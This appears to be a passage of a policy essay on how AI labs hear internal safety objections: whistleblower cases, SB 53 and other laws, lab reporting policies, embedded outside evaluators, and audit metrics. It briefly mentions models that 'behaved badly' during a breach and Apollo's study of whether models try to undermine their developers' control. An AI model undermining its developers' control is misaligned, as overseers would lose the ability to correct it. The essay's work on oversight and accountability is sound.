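Employees whose objections fail inside a lab sometimes raise them outside it. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people for information about financial wrongdoing. Three-quarters of the people it rewarded had first tried to solve the problem within their organisations.

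Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign.

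In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to The Washington Times (2024), they wanted companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, create an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent organisations, and not retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accompanying charges thin, but suggested this might be because the agreements stopped employees from saying more. A month later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators.

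Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied by pointing to the anonymous hotline it had opened in April. OpenAI also said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements. In October 2024 it became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The protests of 2024 therefore changed the conditions under which people could speak, but there is no public evidence that they changed a release.

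The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 was much larger. Korbak and his colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among its signatories. Signing with hundreds of others is far safer than objecting alone, especially when the chief scientist has also signed. But the signatories asked for a way to slow the whole industry, so no executive had to explain why a particular model was safe enough to launch. Although the petition showed how widespread the worry was, any signatory with doubts about the next release still had to raise them separately.

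The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, affected public debate more than most resignations do. NPR reports that the Hugging Face breach contributed to Coxon's departure, and that the accompanying warnings caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Around that time, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators deep access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. The resignation probably added to the pressure on both companies, although the breach alone might have been enough to prompt the promises.

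An employee who resigns to make an objection heard can do so only once, immediately loses access to the evidence, and leaves behind a team with one fewer sceptic. A lab that learns of serious objections mainly from resignation letters is losing the people it most needs at the next review.

### Which objections the law protects

US law protects people who report crimes and regulatory violations much better than people who think a lawful decision is dangerous. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, narrows this gap. Its whistleblower section, reproduced by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but the company need not have broken any law. The employee can report to California's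 attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so. The company may also have to pay a successful employee's legal fees. The fines, however, are small for companies whose revenue can exceed $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts them at up to $10,000 per violation.

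The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this could include most people whose work relates to safety, or only a few specialists, and that a court may have to decide. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticises the definition as narrow. Contractors and outside evaluators are not covered, though labs often hire contractors to attack models and run evaluations. The provisions also apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

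The definition of danger is narrow too. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways. The law would probably protect an evaluator who reports a belief that a new model would give expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon, even if the planned release followed every rule. It may not protect an evaluator who reports a fear that criminals will use the model to attack hospitals' computers, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Yet misuse by human hackers was one of the main reasons OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their models in 2026.

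Any employee in California can report a violation of law, however, and LawAI notes that a large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own published framework. A lab could therefore strengthen dissent by writing into its framework that no model may launch until the decider has answered every recorded objection in writing. Ignoring an objection would then break the law, and any employee could report it with legal protection. But this legal risk also gives a lab's lawyers a reason to keep such promises vague or leave them out.

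New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in two respects. LawAI notes that the New York law covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Employees will then be able to report violations of these requirements too.

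In the European Union, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the Act. According to a summary in an appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive covers current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and board members. It protects people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI describes a healthy risk culture as one where staff feel comfortable raising concerns and the company does not retaliate against those who inform the authorities. The code is useful guidance, but it gives a dismissed employee much less protection than a right to sue.

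Congress has considered a national law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, without requiring 50 casualties. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Congress had not passed it by January 2026.

### What the labs promise

OpenAI's policy covers more subjects than any of these laws. It prohibits retaliation against employees and contractors over any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society, and its examples include weak safeguards and gaps in the launch process. As written, this protects an employee who thinks a lawful release is unsafe.

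OpenAI's promise against retaliation may be hard to enforce. AIWI called the company's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, but found that the promise was not legally binding beyond what the law already requires. It also found no route of appeal and no published measure of how well the system works. The policy did not mention some of SB 53's requirements, such as monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may meet them in practice.

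When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, the compliance team checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, or conclude that the appropriate people have already decided. This process is reasonable if executives have not heard the argument, but it offers little to an evaluator who objects because executives heard it and rejected it.

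Anthropic's published reporting policy covers reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI notes that Anthropic does not present the reporting policy as a complete whistleblowing policy. It seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the reporting channel, which would help fill one of SB 53's gaps.

| | Who has protection? | For which reports? | What remedy? | Does it cover disagreement over a lawful release? |
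|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or violations of the law's AI rules | A lawsuit with a heavy burden on the company; court orders; legal fees | Yes, if the feared harm meets the definition of catastrophic risk |
| California's general law | All employees | Violations of law, including a large developer's failure to follow its framework | A lawsuit; fines of up to $10,000 | No |
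| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law, or substantial danger to public health or safety | A lawsuit | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Possible violations of EU law | Set by each country's law | Generally not |
| OpenAI's policy | Staff, contractors and other workers | Any good-faith safety concern | Internal discipline of whoever retaliates | Yes, but it may be unenforceable |
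| Anthropic's policy | Staff and, apparently, some partners | Suspected violations of its scaling policy | Internal | No |

Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's policy clearly protects employees who talk to an outside evaluator, since an evaluator is neither a manager nor a public authority. This omission matters because labs increasingly cite outside evaluators as evidence of their own trustworthiness, and those evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look.

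AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. It cites research finding that people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally first, so they would make up most of the cases even if going to a regulator were just as risky. The advice is still sensible, and a lab that wants people to use its procedure could pay for the lawyer.

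### Letting outsiders in

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. Their late-August report helped the public understand the scale of the attack and how badly the models had behaved, though the investigators called their work brief. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face announced the breach, and kept quiet about at least one other incident for weeks until outside investigators found it. All three writers campaign for or advise whistleblowers, and Koch runs AIWI, so they are not neutral, but the order of events supports their argument that a company policing itself shares what it chooses to.

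In September, Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. OpenAI also signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means no court will enforce it.

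OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed in its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's project looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

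This is more than outsiders had before, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December to review a selection of the company's alignment tests. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. They may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about it.

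The limits on talking to staff matter most for dissent. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

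An evaluator with doubts about a release would therefore have to tell OpenAI about a conversation with Apollo or already be on OpenAI's list. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who are not on the list. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce's right to report to OpenAI's board may prove more valuable than its access. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete version, and Transluce can take its concerns to the committee directly. This will give the directors information that executives have not edited, which the board badly lacked in 2023. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

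Anthropic has gone further with METR, giving it employee-level access in October (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). In November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. NPR notes that the findings alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation, so the access did not prevent METR from publishing awkward findings. But both companies can still end these arrangements, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism.

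An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. At the 2026 pace of releases, a lab could put out several generations of models before the first audit.

### What an auditor should count

An auditor who wants to know whether a lab listens to objections should ask for four figures each year:

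1. Dissents filed, with the number that came in anonymously and the stage at which each arrived.
2. Releases that the lab delayed, restricted or withheld after a dissent.
3. Overrides, with the share in which the decider gave written reasons. The auditor should read a sample of these and check whether they answer the objection.
4. Dissenters who still work at the lab a year later, compared with colleagues in similar jobs.

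Each figure can mislead if read alone. If a lab records no dissents, its staff may agree with its decisions or be afraid to object. A lab that changes many releases may have a good process or very poor products, and executives could inflate the number of changed releases by counting launches that were already late as delayed for safety. The figures are harder to manipulate together. Forty dissents, no changed releases and identical replies to every objection would be a bad sign at almost any lab.

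The fourth figure is the most direct test of whether objecting is safe, but the numbers will be small. Suppose that 12% of comparable colleagues leave in a typical year and that the lab has ten known dissenters. Even if nobody retaliates, there is about an 11% chance that at least three of them will leave in a year. An auditor should therefore combine several years of data, interview the people who left, and look at the pay, promotions and assignments of those who stayed. The auditor should also survey the rest of the staff anonymously, because the figures leave out people who had an objection but did not file it.

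Like the holder of a veto, the auditor should not depend on the chief executive for reappointment. The board's safety committee could appoint the auditor for three or four years and send the lab's staff the same summary it sends the directors.

These protections and outside checks still have to let labs keep some things secret. If an employee gives documents to a friendly researcher, a foreign intelligence service may get them from that researcher's laptop. Leaks can also damage safety work. Korbak and his colleagues complain that the news report on Astra's design undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit such designs. If outsiders could read every internal message, some employees would probably stop writing down their doubts.

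But these are mostly reasons to control technical details, and an auditor can report on dissent without publishing those. The auditor could work on the lab's own machines and give the full findings to the board's committee. The public version would contain the totals, the general subject of each redaction and any access the lab refused. A fixed period for repairs, perhaps 45 days, would prevent the lab from postponing publication indefinitely. In a small safety team, even totals can identify someone. For example, a report of one dissent and one departure could reveal who objected. The auditor may therefore need to publish some figures only every two or three years and give the annual ones to the directors.
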